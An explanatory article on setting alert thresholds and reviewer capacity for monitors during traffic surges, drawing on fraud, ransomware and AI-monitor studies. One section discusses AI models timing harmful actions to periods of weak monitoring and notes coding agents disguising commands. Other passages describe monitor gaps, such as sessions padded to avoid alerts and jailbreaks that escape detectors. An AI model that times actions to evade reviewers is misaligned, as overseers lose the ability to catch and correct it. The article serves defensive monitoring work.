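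According to Stripe's *Preparing for peak shopping season 2026* (2026), the value of fraud at a group of retailers from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2025 was 1.7 times that of a typical four-day period, while spending was almost four times its usual level. Fraud therefore made up less than half its usual share of spending. The US figures for 2023 fit the same pattern. Daily suspected attempts rose by 12% while their share of purchases fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, which implies that daily purchases were about 87% above their usual level.

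Other companies' figures for the holidays are harder to compare:

- Visa (2025) blocked 40% more suspected fraud in Europe on Black Friday 2025 than on the Friday before, and 140% more than on Black Friday 2024. Only the 40% concerns the peak. The 140% also reflects a year's change in fraud and in Visa's ability to detect it.
- For the 2024 holiday weekend, Visa reported a 200% rise in suspected fraud worldwide. TransUnion's daily count for that season was 30% lower than a year earlier. Visa sees card payments and TransUnion sees online shops' decisions, so the two can differ.
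- American Banker's *Bots and gift card theft drive holiday fraud surge* cites the software company NICE Actimize, which found 21% more attempts in Thanksgiving week than in a typical week. Their total value was 32% higher.
- Bajwa, in *Fighting seasonal fraud spikes*, reports that fraudulent activity in Cyber Monday week was more than four times its October level, and was still up 143% approaching Christmas. Bajwa works for the fraud-prevention company SEON.
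- Sift's *Black Friday 2025 Fraud Trends* shows a rising share. Attempts to take over customers' accounts reached 1.87% over the 2025 holiday weekend, compared with 1.64% for the year to date. A thief takes over an account by logging in, often weeks before spending anything, so this share can rise while fraud's share of payments falls.

Almost all these companies sell fraud prevention and benefit when shops worry about the holidays, which makes their reports of a falling fraud share more credible. Attempts at payment fraud probably do increase during the sales, often by between 10% and 100%, but honest purchases increase more. A fraud team should therefore expect both more fraud and lower precision.

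None of this shows that fraudsters are deliberately hiding. They may be active in November because shops have more stock and ship it faster, or because stolen gift cards are easy to sell. Confirmed fraud also doesn't always peak with sales. In the card data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, the number of fraudulent cards was highest in February 2015, two months after Christmas. Reliable figures for confirmed fraud in the 2026 season can't exist yet because of the label delay.

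The extra fraud can also begin before the surge. In Stripe's 2025 data, fraud started to climb on November 8, while spending stayed near its usual level for the quarter until about November 17. An operator that strengthened its defenses only when traffic jumped would have acted about nine days late.

### Attacks when few people are watching

People often cite the timing of ransomware attacks as proof that attackers wait for holidays. In these attacks, gangs break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand money to restore them. Many also steal data before encrypting the files.

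In Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), a survey by a security company, 52% of organisations that had been targeted said the attack came on a weekend or holiday. A year has 104 weekend days and, in many countries, around ten public holidays, so about 31% of attacks would fall on these days if they were spread evenly. Attackers therefore seem to strongly prefer weekends and holidays.

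The comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on how respondents with several attacks answered. If an organisation suffered two attacks at random times and answered yes if either fell on a weekend or holiday, it would have a 1 − 0.69², or about 52%, chance of answering yes. Semperis also found that 60% of attacks followed a major corporate event, such as a merger. That figure also needs a baseline, because a large organisation may nearly always have had such an event recently.

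Records with timestamps are better evidence. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 incidents that the security company's teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88.1% of ransomware outside business hours, which Sophos defines as 8 am to 6 pm, Monday to Friday, in the victim's local time. Those off-hours make up 118 of the week's 168 hours, or 70%, so attackers launched ransomware about three times as often per hour outside business hours as during them. For data theft, 78.85% took place outside business hours, which is about 1.6 times the hourly rate during business hours.

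However, the ransomware launches were spread almost evenly over the days of the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. An even spread would put about 29% of them on weekends. To reach Semperis's figure of 52% for weekends and holidays, almost a quarter of all attacks would have to fall on the ten or so weekday holidays. The two companies studied different organisations, but the timestamps suggest that attackers prefer nights much more than weekends. Sophos also charted 321 cases with known start times over a longer period, from January 2023 to October 2025, and 37.1% began between 11 pm and 3 am, which is a sixth of the day.

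Night attacks help separate the two motives. An office network carries little legitimate traffic at midnight, so an intruder is less able to hide in it. A preference for that hour suggests that attackers value the absence of people more than the cover of heavy traffic. But a victim's night may be the attacker's working day. Defenders may also stop more daytime attacks before any ransomware runs, in which case the timestamps reflect attackers' chances of success as well as their choices.

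The incidents were also short, with a median of three days between an attacker's entry and detection. That is long enough to wait for nightfall, but an attacker who wanted to strike on a particular holiday would usually have to break in shortly beforehand or risk being detected first.

Some criminals seem able to wait much longer. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) examined card details that appeared on two criminal markets. Between 85% and 93% of the accounts were linked to attacks at least 12 months earlier, in which criminals had used automated guessing to find valid card numbers. Visa believes the criminals deliberately waited for victims to move on and for "monitoring fatigue" to set in. But it also says such releases are a way to advertise a criminal market, and sellers might well give away old numbers for that purpose because newer ones are worth more.

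Defenders help create the quiet periods. Semperis found that 78% of organisations cut the staff of their security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, by half or more on weekends and holidays. Another 6% of respondents said nobody staffed theirs at those times. Alerts then wait longer, which makes an attack more likely to succeed even if the attacker did not choose the timing deliberately.

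### The inspection game

If attackers choose when to act, an operator can't schedule its checks based only on when past attacks happened, because attackers can switch to other times. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an attacker picks a time and a defender divides a fixed number of checks among the possible times.

Suppose a security team can do one thorough audit, either in an ordinary week or in the week of a launch. The audit would have a 90% chance of finding an attack made in the ordinary week, but only 60% in the launch week, when there is more to search. The team finds no attacks in a week it doesn't audit.

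| Chance of finding the attack | Attack in the ordinary week | Attack in the launch week |
|---|---|---|
| Team audits the ordinary week | 90% | 0% |
| Team audits the launch week | 0% | 60% |

If the team always audits the launch week, an attacker who learns this will strike in the ordinary week and escape. Always auditing the ordinary week fails in the same way. The team should therefore choose at random. If *q* is the probability that it audits the launch week, it has a 0.9 × (1 − *q*) chance of finding an attack in the ordinary week and a 0.6 × *q* chance of finding one in the launch week. The attacker will pick the week with the lower chance, so the team does best by making them equal:

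0.9 × (1 − *q*) = 0.6 × *q*, which gives *q* = 0.6.

The team now has a 36% chance of finding the attack in either week, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting. Tossing a fair coin would be worse, because it would give the team a 45% chance in the ordinary week but only 30% in the launch week, and the attacker would choose the launch week.

A 36% chance of discovery may be enough to deter the attack. If the attacker gained 1 unit from success and lost 2 from discovery, attacking would bring an average of 0.64 × 1 − 0.36 × 2 = −0.08, which is worse than doing nothing. With a predictable audit, the same attack would bring 1.

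The best audit probabilities depend on what the attacker wants. If the attacker lost nothing by being discovered, but valued a success in the launch week twice as much as one in the ordinary week, the team would have to make the attacker's average gain equal in the two weeks, rather than the chance of discovery. It would then audit the launch week about 90% of the time.

The invented company has many small checks to divide between an ordinary day and a surge day, instead of one large audit. Its reviewers can examine 500 alerts in total over the two days, and we assume managers can move shifts from one day to the other. Reviewers pick alerts at random within each day, so no hour of that day is safer for an attacker than another. For the last column, we assume 20 harmful sessions on each day.

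| Alerts examined on the ordinary day | Alerts examined on the surge day | Chance of catching an attack on the ordinary day | Chance of catching an attack on the surge day | Harmful sessions caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 (all of them) | 250 | 80% | 16% | 19.3 |
| 150 | 350 | 56% | 23% | 15.7 |
| 75 | 425 | 28% | 28% | 11.1 |

The plan in the last row is best against an attacker who knows the plan and picks the easier day, because it raises the chance of catching the attack from 16% to 28%. But it is easily the worst plan if harmful sessions occur regardless of date. An alert on the ordinary day is more than five times as likely to be real as one during the surge, so moving reviews to the surge means finding fewer harmful sessions.

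The choice therefore depends on how many attackers time their actions. With these numbers, equal protection catches more than the first plan only if about two-thirds of harmful sessions come from people who choose the weaker day. The fraud evidence doesn't support a share that high. A smaller share would justify equal protection if the attackers who wait do much more damage, which is plausible for a ransomware gang. For most operators, a plan like the one in the middle row is a reasonable compromise, and adding reviewers for the surge is better than any of these plans.

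### People who misuse AI systems

People who use AI systems to commit fraud or break into networks have the same reasons as other criminals to time their attacks. There seems to be no public data on whether their use of AI clusters around launches or holidays. Investigators can rarely provide it because, as Sophos points out, it is almost impossible to prove that an attacker used AI to write a deceptive email. AI developers are in a better position to do so, because they could compare the activity of accounts they later banned with total traffic on the same dates.

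A jump in misuse when a more capable model launches wouldn't prove that attackers were hiding among the new users, because the model itself may attract misusers as soon as it is available. The hour of use may also reveal little. If a developer has customers around the world, it is midnight for some potential victim at every hour of the day, and an attacker who strikes at midnight in the victim's time zone could have prepared the attack with an AI system days earlier. Preparation for a holiday attack might therefore appear in a misuse monitor's data during an ordinary week.

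### AI models that might choose their moment

A model might also take a harmful action that no user asked for. There seems to be no public evidence that a model has delayed such an action until monitoring was weaker. The closest evidence is that OpenAI's monitor caught internal coding agents disguising commands, but those agents were working around an obstacle in their task.

To time an action to a surge, a model would need several things at once:

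- **An aim that lasts.** The model would have to want something that it expected reviewers to stop, and still want it later.
- **The date and what it means.** Many agents can read a computer's clock, and news of a launch is public, so this is the easiest condition to meet.
- **Some knowledge of the monitoring.** A model may have learned from published descriptions that people review alerts and can read only so many. How long the queue is today is normally internal information.
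- **A chance to wait.** A user usually decides when a session starts, and many agents remember little from one session to the next.

The last condition protects operators less as agents run for longer and keep more notes between sessions. Agents seldom need reviewers' rotas or live queue lengths for their work, so operators can still make it harder for them to time their actions to peaks by keeping this information out of the files and tools they can reach.

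An operator can also test directly whether a model times its actions, by giving it the same tasks with different dates or different information about how busy reviewers are. A change in behaviour is a clear warning, but the absence of one is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test. A rise in harmful sessions during a real launch would also be weak evidence of deliberate timing, since new users bring unfamiliar tasks on which a model may go wrong without planning to.

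For now, the inspection game gives AI developers a reason to keep some random checks running at all times, but not to give up most of their ordinary reviews to guard against models that wait for peaks.

### Whether to publish monitoring rates

People disagree about whether AI developers should publish how much activity they monitor and how many alerts they review. The main argument for publishing is that outsiders can't otherwise judge a developer's claims. OpenAI, for example, reported almost complete coverage of its internal coding traffic, but outside evaluators gave a lower figure for the share of its strongest models' activity eligible for monitoring. Published rates also let customers compare developers and may deter attackers who would otherwise assume they aren't being monitored.

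The argument against publishing coverage figures is that attackers read them too. A figure of 75% shows that there is a gap, and a breakdown by product or hour would show where it is. Models may also learn these details, since developers train them on public text.

The inspection game settles part of this dispute. The security team that audits the launch week with a probability of 60% can safely publish this probability, because an attacker who knows it still faces a 36% chance of discovery in either week. The team only has to keep the result of each random choice secret. Publication is riskier for a company that reviews 250 alerts every day, whatever the traffic, because anyone who knows this can work out that the surge is the best time to attack. Publication is therefore most dangerous for operators whose protection is uneven, who are also the operators outsiders have most reason to question.

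Keeping a pattern secret does little good when it is obvious. Attackers can guess that security teams are small at Christmas without reading Semperis's survey. The details worth protecting are those an outsider couldn't guess, such as which products the monitor doesn't cover and which nights have no reviewer.

A developer could publish its coverage and review rates averaged over several months, and show outside evaluators the daily figures. The evaluators would need permission to say publicly whether monitoring stayed reliable during launches and holidays.

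## Choosing a threshold for the peak

The invented company expects about 1,216 alerts on launch day and has enough reviewers to handle 250. Before the launch, it has to decide which sessions people will read. It can keep its usual threshold, use past peaks to set a different one for the season, or have reviewers start with the highest-scoring session and work down until their time runs out.

If the operator keeps the usual threshold, a session needs the same score as before to become an alert. If harmful sessions look the way they always have, the monitor still flags 80% of them, and the operator can compare this week's alerts directly with last month's. The number of alerts varies with traffic. This choice is right when review capacity can grow with the number of alerts, or when existing capacity is enough for even the high forecast.

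With a seasonal threshold, the operator instead picks a false-alarm rate or a number of alerts, then finds the score that would have produced it on past peak days. The detection rate varies, and normally falls because the threshold is higher. This method suits monitors that block actions, since they must decide at once and have no queue to sort. It works only if the next peak resembles earlier ones. For a review team, the target should be a number of alerts. Bringing the company's false-alarm rate back to 0.02% wouldn't be enough, because sessions have tripled.

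Reviewing up to capacity fixes the number of cases people read and lets the cut-off score vary. It suits review after the event, as long as alerts can wait to be sorted. A team that works around the clock could review the ten or so highest-scored sessions each hour. Some monitors give only coarse scores, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10, so hundreds of sessions may tie at the cut-off. Reviewers should then choose among the tied sessions at random.

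### What the top 250 would contain

How many harmful sessions the company catches this way depends on how its scores are distributed. Suppose that harmless and harmful scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The figures already given for the company then settle the rest:

1. Put the scores on a scale where harmless sessions on an ordinary day average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold, which 0.02% of them exceed, is then at 3.54.
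2. The monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the average, so harmful sessions average 3.54 + 0.84 = 4.38.
3. The doubled false-alarm rate in the surge is equivalent to moving the whole harmless curve up by 0.19.
4. Reviewers read the top 250 of 3,000,000 sessions. Guess that 13 of these are harmful. The other 237 are the top 0.0079% of harmless sessions, which begins 3.78 standard deviations above their average, at 0.19 + 3.78 = 3.97.
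5. That cut-off is 0.41 below the harmful average, so 66% of harmful sessions score above it. Since 66% of 20 is about 13, the guess in step 4 was right.

Reviewers who start at the top of the sorted queue therefore catch about 13 of the 20 harmful sessions, compared with about 3 if they pick alerts at random. Sorting takes almost no effort, so any team with more alerts than it can read should do it.

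The next table compares the three choices across the company's forecasts. Newcomers have their own curve, slightly higher than existing users', which doesn't change the central result. The seasonal threshold is set to produce 250 alerts in the central forecast. For the first two choices, reviewers are assumed to pick at random where there are more alerts than reviews.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
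| Sessions | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Alerts at the usual threshold | 716 | 1,216 | 1,966 |
| Alerts at the seasonal threshold | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Harmful sessions caught, usual threshold | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Harmful sessions caught, seasonal threshold | 13.2 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Harmful sessions caught, top 250 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 12.3 |

The seasonal threshold works as well as ranking when the forecast is right. If the forecast is too high, reviewers have time to spare, and if it is too low, they again get more alerts than they can review. The company can also keep its usual threshold, so that every alert stays on record, and sort the queue by score.

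Ranking doesn't replace reviewers, though. With enough people to read all 1,216 alerts, the company would catch 16 harmful sessions instead of 13. Reading only the top 250 has the same effect as raising the threshold, and lets about three more harmful sessions through each day. The other 966 alerts include roughly one harmful session in every 350, compared with one in 19 among the top 250. Whether the extra reviews are worth paying for depends on how much damage a single session can do.

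Real scores may not follow bell curves. Suppose the launch includes a feature that makes just 300 harmless sessions look exactly like harmful ones. Those sessions would take up much of the top of the list, and the number of harmful sessions caught would fall from 13 to 11.

Raising the threshold slightly can also make a detector miss most attacks of one type. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI model do something it would normally refuse. For one family of jailbreaks against Llama-2, a detector caught all the attacks when its false-alarm rate was 7.6%, but only 11% of them at 5.4%. The attacks' scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold. An operator should therefore test a higher threshold separately on each kind of harm it knows about.

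### What raising a threshold has cost elsewhere

The Dutch bowel-cancer screening programme measures blood in stool samples and offers a colonoscopy to people who test positive. In 2014, its first year, the programme made more referrals than hospitals could handle, according to Kooyker, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020) in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*. Halfway through the year, it therefore raised its threshold for a positive test from 15 to 47 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram.

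| First screening round | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People testing positive | 10.1% | 6.3% |
| Cancers and advanced growths found per 1,000 people | 43.3 | 31.5 |

The change cut positive tests by 38% and findings by 27%. The next round, two years later, found some of what the first had missed, but total findings over both rounds were still lower for people first tested at the higher threshold (45.6 per 1,000 compared with 52.6). The two groups were invited in different halves of the year and differed in age, but the gap remained after adjusting for age. A monitor usually doesn't screen a finished session again, so it has no later round in which to find what it missed.

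Smaller cuts in capacity can lead to fewer missed cases. *Evidence-Based Selection on the Appropriate FIT Cut-Off Point in CRC Screening Programs* estimates that a programme with capacity for 10% fewer colonoscopies than it needs would have to raise its threshold from 20 to 25 micrograms, and would miss 3.6% of the cancers and high-risk growths it had been finding. It would stop examining the people with the weakest signs of disease.

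This works only if the cases just above the threshold are much less likely to be harmful than those at the top. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) studied real online payments, about 3.5% of which were fraudulent. Reviewing the riskiest 0.5%, 1% and 2% of payments caught 9.2%, 18.8% and 34.4% of the money in fraudulent payments, so halving the number of reviews roughly halved the amount caught. There was far more fraud than reviewers could reach, and in the top 1%, 89% of the money flagged was fraudulent. A shop like this loses a lot by raising its threshold, while the invented company, most of whose alerts are false, loses much less. An operator can tell which case it resembles by checking how quickly precision falls as reviewers move down the list on an ordinary day.

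Reviewers can also rank cases by both suspicion and potential harm. When Wu multiplied each payment's score by its amount, the top 1% contained 38.4% of the fraudulent money, twice as much as when ranking by score alone. However, the fraudulent share of the flagged money fell to 33%. For AI agents, the equivalent of the amount might be what a session can access, such as customer data or live systems.

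### When a limit on alerts becomes permanent

An alert limit based on capacity can hide how much the monitor misses, because the queue always looks manageable. U.S. Bank limited the alerts from its money-laundering monitor for years. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* states that the bank based these limits on staffing instead of risk and deliberately concealed this from its regulator. In 2012, the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes agency.

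The bank knew its limits were causing it to miss suspicious activity, because investigators regularly took a sample of cases from just below the cut-off and examined them as if they had been alerts. In November 2011 the bank's own staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of these cases had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. When it later re-examined six months of activity without the limits, it found another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 reports. The parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and FinCEN's settlement added $70 million. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

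A three-day limit that managers know about is far easier to defend. But a temporary limit can easily stay in place if nobody measures the cases below it, so the operator should set an end date in advance and have reviewers sample those cases while the limit is in force.

The bank's test would be less informative for the invented company. In the bell-curve example, only about one in 195 of the sessions ranked from 251 to 500 is harmful, so a sample of 50 would have only a 23% chance of containing any harmful sessions. Finding none would give little reassurance. When harm is this rare, the operator also needs injected test cases, which it creates to look harmful.

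### Learning a threshold from past peaks

Public health agencies have long used seasonal thresholds to detect outbreaks. *Alert Threshold Algorithms and Malaria Epidemic Detection* describes the simplest kind, which sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the case numbers from the same week in other years. This method compares a week in July with other Julys, and one extreme year has little effect on the threshold.

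The UK Health Security Agency uses a more elaborate method every week, described in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025). The method fits a trend and a seasonal pattern to the previous five years of case counts. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak doesn't raise the threshold and hide a new one. The count should exceed the threshold in only 0.5% of weeks without an outbreak.

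Covid-19 made five years of history nearly useless. The agency switched to daily counts and a 42-day baseline that ended two weeks before the day of the forecast. It also learned that dividing by volume can mislead. The method at first adjusted for the number of tests, which jumped in March 2021 when schools began testing pupils regularly. When the number of tests fell about a week later, the share of positive tests rose and more areas received a red warning. The agency dropped the adjustment and used case numbers alone. An operator who watches the share of sessions flagged could see a similar false jump when a launch ends and harmless traffic drops.

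These health thresholds apply to weekly or daily totals, but a monitor needs a threshold for individual scores. To set one, the operator takes harmless sessions from past peaks, rescores them with the current version of the monitor, and finds the score that only the chosen share of them exceeds. A random sample of unchecked sessions will do, since nearly all are harmless.

### How many harmless cases it takes

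A threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on past cases often gives a higher rate on new ones. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by drawing 1,000 datasets from two bell curves. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept false alarms in the data to 5%. The true rate exceeded 5% about half the time, because a threshold fitted to a sample is as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high.

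To be confident of staying under a limit, the operator needs a margin, and with too few cases no margin is large enough. Call the limit on the false-alarm rate α, and suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* harmless cases. The true rate will exceed α only if none of those cases came from the top α of all harmless scores. Each case has a 1 − α chance of falling outside that top share, so all *n* do so with probability (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the operator accepts a chance δ of being wrong, this probability must be no greater than δ, which gives

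*n* ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

For a limit of 5% and a 5% chance of error, log(0.05) / log(0.95) is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 harmless cases. For the company's limit of 0.02%, log(0.05) / log(0.9998) gives about 15,000. When the limit is small and the chance of error is 5%, dividing 3 by the limit gives a good approximation. The harmless cases must be separate from those used to train the monitor.

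The minimum buys a rather blunt threshold. With 15,000 cases, the company would have to use the very highest harmless score, which would typically let it catch about 61% of harmful sessions in the surge. A threshold exactly at the 0.02% limit would catch 74%. With 3,000,000 cases, the company could use roughly the 560th-highest score and get almost the full 74%. (Both figures assume that reviewers read every alert.)

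The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population as the ones the monitor will face. An operator can easily collect 15,000 sessions, but if 10,000 of them come from one customer running the same script, those 10,000 provide little more information than one would. Taking one session per customer helps. Payments made on the same day are also related, so Wu resampled whole days when estimating the uncertainty in the fraud results.

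Sessions from one launch also share its conditions, so they can be used to certify a threshold for that kind of launch, but not to show that the next launch will be similar. Being 95% confident that a threshold would hold in at least 95% of launches would require 59 past launches in which it had held, and the company has only two. The formula can therefore rule out a threshold based on too little data, but it can't guarantee that a threshold will hold in a new kind of peak.

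### Why the cases must come from a peak

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector's false-alarm rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four AI models. The rate was lower when they set the threshold using equally small samples of real users' prompts, so sample size alone did not explain the high rate.

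Correcting the threshold using real users' prompts brought false alarms back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered the same detector's average detection rate across 12 kinds of attack from 97% to 57% on Llama-2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama-3. The earlier detection rates had depended on far more false alarms than the 5% limit allowed. An operator who sets a threshold on quiet days may similarly overestimate how well its monitor works.

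*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports an even larger failure in a guardrail for AI agents that relies on text similarity. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two AI models. If all the replies were independent and new ones were of the same kind, that result would support a false-alarm rate of at most about 1.6%. But when the requests were of new types and included material in new formats, the guardrail wrongly flagged 7.8% of replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. The stricter threshold also reduced the number of harmful cases it detected for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

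A product launch also brings new requests and formats. If the company has no comparable launch to learn from, it can set the threshold with harmless cases from the small early release that it also uses to check its signals.

### A monitor that ranks well and catches nothing

Developers often summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The measure covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag far more cases than anyone could read.

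In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that try to predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times. One of the monitors that read the agent's activations (its internal signals) had a ranking score of 0.92 across individual attempts. But at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once.

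Gao set the thresholds of three other monitors in the study to keep false alarms to 10%, but their rates were between 18.7% and 20.0%. There were enough harmless cases for setting these thresholds, since the formula requires 29 for a 10% limit and Gao had 100. The certificate no longer applied because the tasks had changed. For the monitor at 18.7%, Gao calculated that a rate this high would have had a probability of only 0.17% if the new cases had resembled the old ones.

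The test included only 38 harmful cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set beforehand, so Gao labeled the evidence insufficient. Still, a monitor that caught 10% of such cases on average would miss all 38 less than 2% of the time, if the cases were independent. The result is therefore good evidence that this monitor was nearly useless at this threshold, but it is hard to generalize to other activation monitors because the test covered only one AI model and one type of attack. In two of Gao's other tests, adding activations to a monitor clearly improved detection at the 5% setting.

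In a further test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate. The procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alerts. Gao warns against reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

A very low false-alarm rate requires a very accurate monitor. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal spread, a monitor with a ranking score of 0.92 would catch about 63% of harmful cases at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only about 6% at the invented company's rate of 0.02%. The company's monitor, which catches 80% at that rate, would have a ranking score of 0.999. An operator comparing monitors for a peak should therefore ask for each monitor's detection rate at the false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate, measured on traffic like the operator's own.

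### Longer sessions raise more false alarms

Many monitors check a session repeatedly as the agent works, and a single alarm is enough to make the whole session an alert. If each check has a false-alarm rate *p* and the *n* checks are independent, the share of harmless sessions flagged is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With ten checks at 5% each, a harmless session has a 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%, chance of getting through without an alarm. The other 40% become alerts. Gao gives the figures for several lengths:

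| Checks in a session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Checks within a session are rarely independent, because an unusual task tends to look unusual throughout. Ten checks that each flag 5% of sessions will together flag 5% if they all flag the same sessions, and 50% if no session sets off more than one. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate for a single check how many sessions will become alerts.

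New users or a more capable model may bring longer sessions during a surge, and longer sessions have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose the company's usual false-alarm rate of 0.02% per session comes from ten independent checks at about 0.002% each. If sessions during the launch have 20 checks, the rate doubles to 0.04%, even though each check is as accurate as before. The forecast should therefore include the length of sessions as well as their number.

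The operator can correct for this by setting the threshold on whole sessions. This means recording the highest score in each harmless session from a past peak and applying the sample-size formula to those scores. The method accounts for related checks without the operator having to measure how related they are. *ConfGuard* (2026) shows the benefit for a monitor of AI agents that plan machine maintenance. The target was 5%, but the monitor wrongly flagged an average of 9.8% of windows on one group of machines when thresholds were set on separate windows of sensor data. Basing the thresholds on each machine's whole record brought the rate below 5%.

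If launch sessions are longer than any in the past data, even this threshold will be too low. The company could set a higher threshold for long sessions to keep them from filling the queue. But then one seriously suspicious step would be less likely to raise an alert in a long session than in a short one, and an attacker could exploit that by padding a session with harmless work.

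## Thresholds that adjust themselves and what they stop seeing

A seasonal threshold depends on an accurate forecast, so an unexpectedly large launch would still give the invented company's reviewers more alerts than they can examine. A self-adjusting threshold needs no forecast, because it moves automatically to keep the share of cases flagged near a target. However, it moves up until the number of alerts is back to normal, whether the extra alerts came from Christmas shopping or from harmful behaviour.

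### The rule, one case at a time

The simplest version moves the threshold slightly after every case:

new threshold = old threshold + η(*e* − α)

Here *e* is 1 if the case was an alert and 0 if it wasn't, α is now the target alert rate (the share of all cases that should become alerts), and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an alert raises the threshold by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and a non-alert lowers it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. One alert and nine non-alerts cancel out, so the threshold settles where about one case in ten is an alert.

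Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 10% of them lie above 1.28, so the threshold starts there.

| Case | Threshold | Score | Alert? | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.280 | 0.40 | No | 1.275 |
| 2 | 1.275 | 1.90 | Yes | 1.320 |
| 3 | 1.320 | −0.70 | No | 1.315 |
| 4 | 1.315 | 1.30 | No | 1.310 |
| 5 | 1.310 | 0.20 | No | 1.305 |

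Case 4 would have triggered an alert at the starting threshold, but the alert on case 2 had raised the threshold just enough to prevent one.

The best-known relative of this rule is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Conformal inference puts a range around a forecast so that the true value falls inside it a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. It bases the width of the range on past errors, which works only if the future resembles the past. The adaptive version makes the next range a little wider after each miss and a little narrower after each success. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. The adaptive ranges performed well for all 12, but ranges with a fixed setting failed, for example, for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal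 PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) later showed that the adaptive method is a special case of the threshold rule above.

A forecaster using the rule learns the true value, so a long-run miss rate of 10% gives some information about accuracy. A monitor can run the rule on its alerts alone, without learning which were right. This way, it doesn't have to wait for labels, but the rule can't correct the monitor's mistakes.

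*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive when monitoring prompts to language models. Its classifier, trained on plainly worded prompts, sorted 79% of such prompts into the right risk category but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard. A rule that counts only alerts could keep the number of alerts steady even as accuracy fell that much.

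### Why the alert rate stays on target

Suppose the monitor has scored *T* cases and raised *A* alerts. Adding up all the steps, the threshold has moved by η(*A* − α*T*). Dividing by η*T* gives

*A*/*T* − α = (final threshold − starting threshold) / (η*T*).

The left side is the gap between the actual alert rate and the target. If the threshold stays within a limited range, the gap shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. For example, if the threshold has risen by 2 after 10,000 cases, the gap is 2 / (0.05 × 10,000) = 0.004, so the alert rate is 10.4% instead of the 10% target.

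This calculation holds whatever the scores measure. If an operator replaced the monitor with a random number generator, about 10% of cases would still become alerts. The result holds even if an attacker chooses every score within that range. A steady alert rate therefore shows that the rule is working as designed, but not that the monitor is catching harm.

An alert rate is more informative when nothing forces it back to a target. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, worked with about 2,500 detectors on a computer network, each with its own statistical model of normal traffic. They flagged events that were sufficiently improbable under a detector's model. If the models are right, the probability chosen as the cutoff limits the expected number of alerts. An operator who sees a persistent excess can therefore tell that a model no longer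 fits the traffic, but a self-adjusting threshold soon removes the excess and, with it, the warning.

Reviewing the 250 highest-scored sessions each day hides changes in a similar way, because the number reviewed is always 250. The lowest score on the list still varies, and an operator can chart it.

### How few extra alerts a change produces

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculated how much evidence of a change remains in the alerts. If every score rises by *d* and stays there, the threshold must also end up about *d* higher than it otherwise would have. Each quiet case that becomes an alert leaves the threshold 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05 higher, which is η. The change therefore produces about *d*/η extra alerts before the alert rate returns to its target.

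A jump of 2 standard deviations produces only 40 extra alerts, whether it lasts a day or a year. Atarmla simulated jumps of 0.5 to 3 standard deviations and got exactly the predicted 10 to 60 extra alerts in all 50 runs. If *d* isn't a multiple of η, the total can differ from the formula by up to one alert.

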